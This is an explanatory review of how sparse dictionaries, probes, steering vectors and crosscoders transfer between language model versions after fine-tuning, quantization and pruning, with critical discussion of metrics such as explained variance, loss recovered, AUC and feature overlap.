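# Porting sparse dictionaries, crosscoders and steering vectors between model versions

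## What are these tools, and what does it mean to move one to another model?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Much of the work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, relies on three tools. A sparse dictionary breaks a model's internal numbers into parts that people can name. A probe reads a single property from those numbers, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector changes them so that the model behaves differently. Researchers fit each tool to one particular model, and developers soon replace that model with a new version, so researchers must either rebuild the tool or carry the old one over. They can often carry it over, but it is harder to establish whether it still means what it used to, partly because "the same tool" can mean several things.

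### What the tools read and change

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers use it to pass information to one another. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer for one token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. All three tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

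The steering vector uses this idea in its simplest form. Take texts in which some concept is present and texts in which it is absent, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the concept and $\mu_0$ is the average without it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, build such a vector for sentiment from positive and negative Yelp reviews. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs pushes its output towards positive sentiment.

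A probe also uses a direction, but only to measure the activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score, $w \cdot x + b$. A score above zero counts as a yes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts. The prompts include both "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone aren't enough to identify the harmful requests.

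Probes and steering vectors need somebody to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse dictionary, which most papers call a sparse autoencoder or SAE, finds its own. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

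The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs weak positive ones too. Training minimises the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on active features, so the dictionary learns to describe each activation with a few entries from a huge list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. One of these features activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

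Every feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a separate decoder direction, which it contributes to the rebuilt activation. In a new model, the encoder can fail even where the decoder direction is still good. A feature's label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", is written separately from the dictionary by a person or another language model after looking at texts on which the feature fired. People who move the dictionary to a new model copy its numbers and assume the label still applies.

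### Why reuse them at all

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Further training on conversations, one form of fine-tuning, turns it into a chat model. Distillation fine-tunes a base model on a stronger model's answers. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points in training. New versions appear quickly. Each of the four base models Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months.

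The most obvious reason to reuse dictionaries is the amount of computing and storage needed to train new ones. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. This took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, and they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. When Gemma 3 came out, Google had to train a second suite, Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this took about 110 petabytes of storage and involved training more than a trillion parameters.

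Saving data and computing is a weaker reason to port probes and steering vectors, which need only a few hundred labelled examples and very little computing. But porting any of the three tools also helps researchers compare models. For example, they may want to know what changed inside a chat model that started giving harmful answers after some extra training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a diagnosis of this sort, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features that was trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and then applied to post-trained versions. Because the dictionary stayed fixed, feature number 1,000 is the same entry before and after the extra training. If two dictionaries were trained separately, there would be no agreed correspondence between their features.

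*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies fixed Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to a small Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on four different tasks. The rationale is that if a dictionary stays the same, any change in its output must come from the model. This is true, but an unfamiliar activation can make a feature fire for reasons unrelated to its label, and relying on the label would then give a wrong diagnosis of what changed in the model.

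### Inherited coordinates

A tool built for an old model can work in a new one only if the new model stores its concepts in roughly the same coordinates. A two-dimensional example shows why.

Suppose two models, A and B, have activations with only two numbers, and both represent how French and how polite a text is. Model A stores Frenchness in the first number and politeness in the second, so a very French, mildly polite sentence has the activation (3, 1). Model B represents the same two features rotated by 90 degrees, with Frenchness along the second axis and politeness in the negative direction along the first. The same sentence has the activation (−1, 3) in model B.

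A probe for French from model A has weights (1, 0), so it reads the first number. It returns 3 in A but −1 in B, where the first number is the sentence's politeness with the sign flipped. Likewise, the steering vector (1, 0) makes B's output ruder without changing how French it is. Model B still has all the information, and the distances and angles between sentences are the same in both models. Rotating the probe's weights by 90 degrees to (0, 1) makes it return 3 in B.

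If B were instead a lightly fine-tuned copy of A, its coordinates might have turned by only 10 degrees. The unchanged probe would then return about 2.8, which is mostly Frenchness with a little politeness mixed in, an error too small to notice for many purposes.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small network several times to compress each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers. The digits fell into nearly the same arrangement every time, except that the whole arrangement was rotated or flipped.

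Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a language model's residual stream doesn't change the model's behaviour if the weights that read from and write to the stream are rotated to match. Suppose a layer reads the stream by computing $Wx$. If we replace $x$ by $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation, and $W$ by $WR^\top$, the layer computes $WR^\top Rx$, which equals $Wx$ because $R^\top R$ is the identity. The training task therefore doesn't favour any orientation, and two models that start from different random weights end up in different ones. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits the parent's orientation, and nothing in particular about further training favours a different one.

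The symmetry is imperfect because trained models treat some individual coordinates as special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

The similarity of two models' activations is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompts in base models and their descendants. The similarity was 0.9998 or higher for checkpoints that had gone through reinforcement learning alone, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and between 0.79 and 0.96 for distilled models. In contrast, Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of word vectors from separate training runs and found an average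 cosine of 0.01 between the two vectors for the same English word.

Separately trained models can hold much the same content. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, each trained from a different random start. From the third of the six layers onward, a dictionary from one copy, applied unchanged, reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant guess. After one fitted rotation, it reconstructed 85 to 99% of the variation in their activations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models that each learned a single language. Looking up the matching activation in another model succeeded 0.2% of the time in the raw coordinates and 88.7% after a single rotation.

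A dictionary can fail even on a later version of the same model. McCann applied one from an early checkpoint of a Pythia run (step 3,000) to the final checkpoint (step 143,000), and it again did worse than a constant guess. How well a dictionary transfers depends heavily on how much training separates the two versions.

### Four ways to reuse a tool

Frozen transfer, the option that takes the least work, applies the old tool to the new model unchanged. The GPT-4o and Gemma 3 diagnoses above both work this way. It requires that activation vectors have the same length in both models and that their coordinates have hardly changed, which in practice limits it to closely related models.

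If the fit is poor, one can continue training the old dictionary on the new model's activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*. They started from the base models' dictionaries and trained them on conversations in which the chat models had written the responses. Training converged faster than from scratch, and they could compare the resulting dictionaries directly with the base ones. The danger is that further training can change what a feature responds to without changing its position in the dictionary.

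Joint training builds a new tool for both models at once instead of moving an old one. The main example is the crosscoder, a dictionary with shared feature strengths and a separate decoder direction for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders for model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Joint training requires access to both models and another round of dictionary training.

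The remaining option is to keep the tool's content and translate its coordinates. Researchers run the same ordinary text through both models and fit an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, that turns one model's activations into the other's. In the French example, the map was the 90-degree turn. Mapping is the natural choice for models that share no ancestry, and it works even when their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole dictionaries between models of different sizes this way in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They suggest training a dictionary on a small model and moving it to a large one to save compute.

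### Four senses of "the same"

When researchers report that a moved tool "works", they may mean that it fits the new model's activations, that it fires on the same inputs as before, that it has the same causal effect, or that its label is still true. A tool can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and no single number measures all four. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality even within one model.

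Fit is the easiest to check. The standard measure is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A dictionary that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0, and a negative score means that it does worse, as happened with the unrotated Pythia dictionaries. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues scored at least 0.65 on the model they were made for. One should read explained variance together with L0, the average number of features active on a token, because a dictionary can fit better simply by switching on more features. A jump in L0 after a move is a warning that the old entries no longer describe the activations economically.

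A dictionary can apparently explain most of the variance by matching the overall shape of the activation distribution, without its features representing anything in particular. McCann also trained dictionaries on a tiny two-layer model and fed them random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The dictionaries still explained 94 to 98% of the variance.

Loss recovered is a more demanding test of fit. It is calculated by replacing the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and measuring the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, wiping out the activations raises it to 10.0, and the reconstruction gives 2.4. The dictionary has then recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. This test catches errors that are small in size but affect the model's predictions.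 Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructing the residual stream raised the loss more than reconstructing other parts of the network, although explained variance was about the same. Loss recovered gives some evidence about causal effect, but only for the dictionary as a whole, so a single feature can be wrong without changing the score. It can also make a mediocre reconstruction look good, because wiping out a layer's activations raises the loss so much.

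To test whether a feature fires on the same inputs in both models, one can run the same text through each and correlate the feature's strength token by token. In the Pythia results, the rotation that restored explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99 raised the average correlation per feature from close to zero to only 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer.

The usual measure for probes is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Tsatsos applied base-model probes unchanged to distilled and chat successors, AUC on the original kind of prompt changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. But AUC measures only how prompts are ranked, and a working filter also needs a cut-off. A probe can therefore keep nearly the same AUC in a new model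 and still flag different prompts. On a second set of prompts, the probes in the base models wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the distilled models, the same probes with the same cut-off flagged 38 to 68% of them, while AUC on that set changed by no more than about 0.04.

Cosine similarity tests none of the four senses directly. It compares directions, which only makes sense if both are in the same coordinates. In Tsatsos's study, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors, and the size of the turn did not predict how well the probe worked. High cosines can also mislead. McCann trained a dictionary on each Pythia copy separately and found that decoder directions matched across copies at an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers, even though the encoders failed when moved. This is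 surprising because dictionaries fitted in randomly rotated coordinates should hardly match. With a few thousand features in 512 dimensions, the best chance match has a cosine of around 0.2. Starting all the dictionaries from the same random numbers could produce such agreement, which would then be little evidence about the models.

To compare causal effects, one strengthens a feature or adds a steering vector in both models and compares how their outputs change. The interventions must have equal side effects, since a stronger intervention changes the output more in every respect. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure how far each intervention shifts the model's predictions on neutral text, and compare interventions that shift them equally. They mapped probes and steering vectors between three models from different families. The mapped probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance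 of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of the 12 pairings, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance, so this is a tendency rather than a firm result. The tendency is unsurprising, because a direction can predict a concept by using anything that happens to vary with it, and moving the model's activations along that direction need not change the concept much.

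The label also has to be checked. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept is present whenever the feature fires by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand firings of each feature they examined closely. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. McDougall and colleagues have a model write an explanation of a feature from examples, then pick out the texts on which the feature fires from a shuffled list. For a moved tool, this test should use the old explanation. Writing a new one from the new model's activations would show that the feature has some clear meaning there, but not that it has kept its old meaning.

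The old label may already have been imprecise. Tsatsos's probes were meant to detect harm, but their false alarms on harmless requests suggest that even in the base models they were responding partly to whether a request looked harmful.

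## Does a dictionary trained on a base model work unchanged on its chat version?

A dictionary trained on a base model usually still reconstructs the chat version's activations, but it is less clear whether its features keep their meaning. The question dates from 2024, when interpretability researchers trained matching dictionaries on the base and chat versions of three small models and then swapped them.

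### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat

The main test used Mistral-7B and compared two dictionaries of about 131,000 features in a middle layer, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. Both were trained on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. On the chat model, the base dictionary recovered 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2%, and needed more active features per token.

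The two loss figures differ by more than they appear to. Zeroing the layer raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so each percentage point of loss recovered equals almost 0.09 in loss. The base model's dictionary therefore adds about 0.100 to the chat model's loss, and the chat model's own dictionary adds about 0.086. The difference is small, but the increase from the base model's dictionary is about a sixth larger. Dictionaries also transferred from chat to base, though somewhat less well.

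These results exclude activations with unusually large norms, which occurred on less than 1% of tokens, mostly the token that opens a text and, in Mistral, some newlines. The swapped dictionaries reconstructed these activations so badly that the errors distorted the average scores and disrupted the model's later computations. Excluding special tokens is common practice. *Gemma Scope* and its successor leave out start, end and padding tokens, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary at layer 12, that paper reports unexplained variance of 24% over all tokens and 30% over content tokens alone. The choice of tokens can therefore change a score by nearly as much as moving the dictionary from base to chat.

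The researchers also scored both dictionaries on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions. Both fitted these answers worse than they fitted the Pile, and the base dictionary scored close to the chat one. This suggests that unfamiliar text was a problem for both. Later work measured this problem more carefully.

The swap failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, probably because its chat weights differ from its base weights by an unusually large amount. To handle the unusual activations in Mistral, the researchers trained the base dictionary further on 5 million of the chat model's activations. It then fitted about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million, with the large-norm tokens included. The researchers didn't check whether the repaired features were still interpretable.

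Models fine-tuned for a narrow task show the same split. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applied public dictionaries trained on the base models to a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on Python code.

| | Mistral base | Mistral maths | Gemma base | Gemma Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
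| Loss added by the reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Active features per token (L0) | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |

The Mistral dictionary lost a tenth of the variance but did hardly any extra harm to predictions. The Gemma dictionary was useless. Almost half of its features had never fired on the base model, but nearly all of those fired at least once on the Python model. The outcome was predictable from the activations alone, since their average cosine similarity to the base model's was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This is hardly a fair comparison of fine-tuning on mathematics and on Python, though, because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, where the dictionary was already known to fail.

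The same project correlated the strengths of individual features in the base and fine-tuned models. The average correlation was 0.96 for a sample of Mistral features and 0.39 for a sample of Gemma features, although roughly a tenth of the Gemma features had correlations above 0.8. A few features may therefore still work in a dictionary that fails as a whole.

The project also compared the words that each feature promotes in the two models, and the Gemma features agreed at 0.95. A high score here mainly means that the output matrix has hardly changed, because the calculation multiplies one unchanged decoder direction by each model's output matrix. The project added this explanation as a correction, after the score had at first looked like evidence that the features still had the same effects.

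### The cost of new text and the cost of a new model

A dictionary trained on a base model could work less well on the chat version because the weights have changed or because people use the chat model on different text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They studied two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. For every model and depth, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on the base model, using 2 billion tokens of web-style text. Each dictionary keeps the 100 strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero.

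They then measured unexplained variance for the base model on ordinary text, the base model on chatbot conversations, and the chat model on the same conversations. Moving from ordinary text to conversations raised it by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning.

To estimate the best achievable reconstruction, Galichin and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the chat models, using conversations. The base dictionaries left about 9 percentage points more variance unexplained than the chat dictionaries. The chat dictionaries were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so longer training could widen the gap. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the chat dictionaries had the advantage of learning from conversations. Training a dictionary on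 the base model with conversations would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of training text.

In the Qwen2.5 models, the base dictionaries lost very little performance in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base model resemble the chat model. This would explain why changing the model hurts performance so little, but it explains the small effect of changing the text less well, because the Qwen dictionaries were trained on the same web-style text as the others.

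Not every Qwen dictionary is safe to move. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a dictionary for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version, after the last layer. The dictionary explained only half of the variance on 549 test items. The paper doesn't give a matching base-model score for comparison, so some of the shortfall may come from the unusual items rather than the new model. An earlier check put the fraction of variance explained at 0.82, but it read the activations four layers too early.

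Depth may matter more than model family. Galichin and colleagues stopped three quarters of the way through each model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) went to the end of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words rather than writing from left to right. At five layers from near the bottom to layer 23, inserting the base dictionary into the instruction-tuned model affected its predictions about as much as inserting one trained on that model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary did worse. Fine-tuning would plausibly show most strongly there because the last layers are closest to the choice of words, but two models are not enough to establish a rule.

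A dictionary trained on the base model usually fits well through the early and middle layers after a single round of fine-tuning, if the weights have not moved unusually far. The fit tends to get worse as updates accumulate.

### Do the old features fire in new places?

Galichin and colleagues think that small changes in activations only partly explain why a dictionary still fits after fine-tuning. They propose that fine-tuning leaves the features in place but changes when and how strongly they fire, which they call feature drift. A feature that responded to warnings in product manuals, for instance, might come to fire on dangerous requests. The dictionary would then still reconstruct activations well, but its old labels would be less reliable.

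To test the idea, they ran the same ordinary text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}$$

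MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the reconstruction. Below 1, the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The intersection ratio measures how far the sets of active features agree:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The intersection ratio is 1 if the same features fire in both models and 0 if they share none. Across models and depths, the explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary captures what is new in the chat activations using different features.

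The explained ratio adds less evidence than it seems to, because the tokens were chosen for having two activations that lie far apart, which makes the denominator large. If the activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4 times their squared length. A dictionary with a squared error of 0.2 times that squared length then gets a ratio of 0.5, in the middle of the reported range. So we should roughly expect a ratio below 1 from any dictionary that fits the chat model reasonably well, and the earlier measurements had already shown that these dictionaries do.

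The case for drift therefore rests on the low overlap. With 100 features active in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.5 means 67 are shared, and a ratio of 0.1 means only 18 are. Galichin and colleagues consider one explanation other than drift, that the dictionary describes the chat activations poorly and picks features more or less at random. They reject it because the reconstruction is good.

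The intersection ratio can fall even if no feature has acquired a new role, and good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. Many features near the hundredth place have almost the same strength, so a slight disturbance can push some off the list and bring others on. The ratio counts these weak features as much as the strongest ones. A large dictionary also contains many overlapping directions, and different selections of them can rebuild the same activation about equally well.

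Which features a dictionary learns is partly arbitrary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on the same data from different random starts. With 64 features active per token, about 64% of features were stable from one start to another. The share was 56% with 128 active and close to zero with 256. A list of "drifted" features might therefore look different if someone repeated the analysis with another dictionary of the same quality. This affects the intersection ratio less directly, since Galichin and colleagues used one fixed dictionary for both models.

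Galichin and colleagues report no random-perturbation control, so the low overlap is consistent with drift but doesn't show that drift happened. The control would move each base-model activation in a random direction until it is as far from the original as the chat activation was, then measure the overlap again. If this also gave ratios of 0.1 to 0.5, low overlap would be no evidence of drift. Random noise may well be unable to explain the lowest values, where more than 80 of the 100 features change, but nobody can tell without the control.

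Galichin and colleagues' study of refusal is better evidence because it examines a specific change, which is that chat models reliably decline harmful requests and base models don't. Using the base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for features more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and ranked them once by activity in the base model and once by activity in the chat model. The two lists of 64 had only 5 features in common. In causal tests on the chat model, the features chosen from its own activity influenced refusal much more than those chosen from the base model's.

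So entries learned from the base model alone can take part in a behaviour that the base model lacks. The overlap of 5 in 64 is well above chance, since two random lists would share far fewer than one feature on average, but it should be interpreted with some caution. There is again no baseline for how much the list changes within one model when the prompts change. The prompts also had different formats, and the activations came from the end of the chat template in one model and from a plain line break in the other.

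The result also doesn't rule out new features in the chat model. A direction built from all 64 chat-selected features had a cosine of 0.51 with the directly measured refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest may lie in lower-ranked features of the base dictionary or in directions missing from it. A fixed dictionary cannot distinguish these possibilities because it can describe a change only in terms of the features it already has. Crosscoders do find candidates for features that only the chat model has.

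### What rounding the weights does to the features

Compression helps with the noise question because it changes a model's weights without training it on anything new, so any resulting change in how features fire doesn't come from learning a new role. Compression also matters in practice because researchers generally build dictionaries for full-precision models, while many people run compressed copies.

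Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to between 8 and 4 bits and kept a public dictionary for each model fixed. A feature "survived" if its strengths in the original and rounded models correlated above 0.9. The table compares survival with the change in perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

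| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma 2 2B: perplexity | Gemma 2 2B: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 8 bits, nearly all features survive. At 6 bits, about half of Gemma's features fall below the 0.9 correlation threshold, but none falls below 0.5, so they are degraded but not lost. The survival rate therefore depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raises Pythia's survival rate at 6 bits from 62% to 80%.

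Features that activate weakly are damaged most. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their maximum activation in the original model. When the weights were rounded to 6 bits, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter survived, compared with 92% in the highest. Removing weights instead, with a similar increase in perplexity, damaged largely the same features, and the two sets of damage scores had a rank correlation of 0.98. Some features seem to be easily disturbed however the model is changed.

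This makes the missing baseline in the drift study more serious. Rounding teaches Gemma 2 2B no new behaviour, yet it noticeably changes how half the features fire. The comparison is indirect, because Duan used a different dictionary and measured correlation over a whole text, not overlap on selected tokens. Duan did compare the original model with itself, and every feature survived, but this only confirms that the code works, because a fixed encoder must give the same output for the same input. Fine-tuning studies could more usefully test whether the features that changed after fine-tuning also change after rounding. If a feature changes in both cases, its change after fine-tuning is poor evidence that it has a new role.

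At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of its features fell below the survival threshold. Someone who chose a compression setting by perplexity would have thought this one harmless. But the unrounded Gemma model had a perplexity of 459, or 46 under a second method that gave it more context, and both are very high for a working model of this size. The improvement might not occur in a properly measured model. Pythia's result was similar but less dramatic, with perplexity 2.3% worse at 7 bits and 13.7% of features below the threshold.

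Perplexity is likely to miss some damage because it depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text. A feature can become noisier without changing that probability much, and damage that matters only in rare contexts disappears in the average. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) makes a related case for models whose activations are rounded as well as their weights. It restores chosen features to their full-precision values inside the rounded model and leaves the rest of the activation alone, which could also show which losses matter.

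*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. The paper suggests that one blurred feature may be enough to retrieve a word, while a precise definition needs many features at once and fails when all of them are slightly off. It doesn't test this hypothesis by examining the models' internals. If the hypothesis is right, checking features one at a time would also underestimate the damage.

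Steering vectors are much less sensitive. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted them again from quantized models and found cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.998 with the originals. This may be because each vector is an average over many texts, so rounding errors partly cancel out.

### What removing weights does

Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, so it keeps small weights that receive large inputs.

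A dictionary trained on a model before pruning can still fit the pruned model well. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the Wanda pruning method to remove half the weights in the main layers of Gemma 2 2B. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance, and a new one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The original dictionary preserved the model's predictions slightly better, which suggests that the new one was not a very strong baseline.

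Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested official Gemma dictionaries in the same way. On Gemma 3 1B, unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to only 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights. On Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 26.7% to 37.3%, and active features per token rose from 89 to 112. They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their old dictionaries, at least up to moderate levels of pruning.

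Their own perplexity figures make that advice hard to accept for Gemma 3. The same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the model could no longer predict text, yet the dictionary still explained almost 98% of the variance. A few very large components probably account for most of the variance at that layer, and a dictionary can reproduce them even if the rest of the model no longer works. Here perplexity revealed a failure that explained variance did not, the reverse of Duan's finding.

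Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive pruning are the ones that matter most. They trained separate dictionaries on the original and pruned models, matched their decoder directions, and measured how much the output changed when they removed single features. Well-matched and badly matched features had nearly identical effects, within 1.2% of each other. However, to remove a feature, they replaced the whole activation with the dictionary's reconstruction minus that feature. The measured change therefore seems to include the full reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is removed, so the test could hardly have found a difference.

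A direct test of what pruning does to interventions comes from Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. They start from the disturbance that reaches the dictionary. If pruning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x_{\text{in}}$, where $x_{\text{in}}$ is its input. The average squared size of this change is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x_{\text{in}}\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^{\top})$$

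where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{in}}x_{\text{in}}^{\top}]$ records how large the inputs are in each direction. A change to weights that usually receive large inputs does more harm than an equal change elsewhere. They prove that the dictionary's extra reconstruction error has an upper limit that grows with $\varepsilon^2$. Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs, so it should do the most damage. Wanda takes the size of each input into account separately, and a third method, SparseGPT, also uses the correlations between them, so SparseGPT should do the least.

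One test of whether features remain useful for interventions uses a classifier that has learned a false association, such as one between gender and profession. Removing the few features that carry gender should weaken the association. A second test checks that removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. The table gives average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights removed.

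| | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Explained variance | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Removing a false association | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Affecting only the intended concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning barely lowers the prediction score, but it cuts the first intervention score by more than half and the second by almost four fifths. Wanda doesn't lower the prediction score at all, but it still cuts the first intervention score by about a fifth and the second by about a quarter.

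The theory predicts that magnitude pruning does poorly, but it does not predict the order of the other two methods, since SparseGPT does worse than Wanda on every line. Gupte and colleagues also describe the middle layers as the most fragile. That holds for their average over all measures, but under magnitude pruning, explained variance fell slightly further in the late layers.

The clearest case of lower perplexity not meaning better dictionary transfer is Gemma 2 2B with half its weights removed. SparseGPT left the model with a perplexity of 141 and Wanda left it with 212, so by the usual standard SparseGPT had preserved it better. But averaged over all layers, the old dictionary explained more variance in the Wanda model, and removing its features there broke the false association more effectively.

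## Does further training make an old dictionary useful again?

Training an old dictionary further on a new model's activations usually restores reconstruction with far less compute than training a new dictionary, as it did in the Mistral repair. The individual features are much less certain to recover, and in the most thorough study so far they sometimes did not.

Further training starts from a copy of the old dictionary's weights and continues with the usual objective, using activations collected at the same layer as the new model processes text. Every feature keeps its position, so feature 1,000 in the new dictionary starts as a copy of feature 1,000 in the old one and can keep its label. But the objective has no term that penalises a change in a feature's meaning, so the label may no longer fit after training.

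Google made the chat-model dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 this way, with user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. McDougall and colleagues cite the 2024 swapping experiments as evidence that only a few features should need replacing, but they don't report how many features kept their meaning. Because they changed the model and the text together, either change could explain why a feature differs between the base and chat dictionaries.

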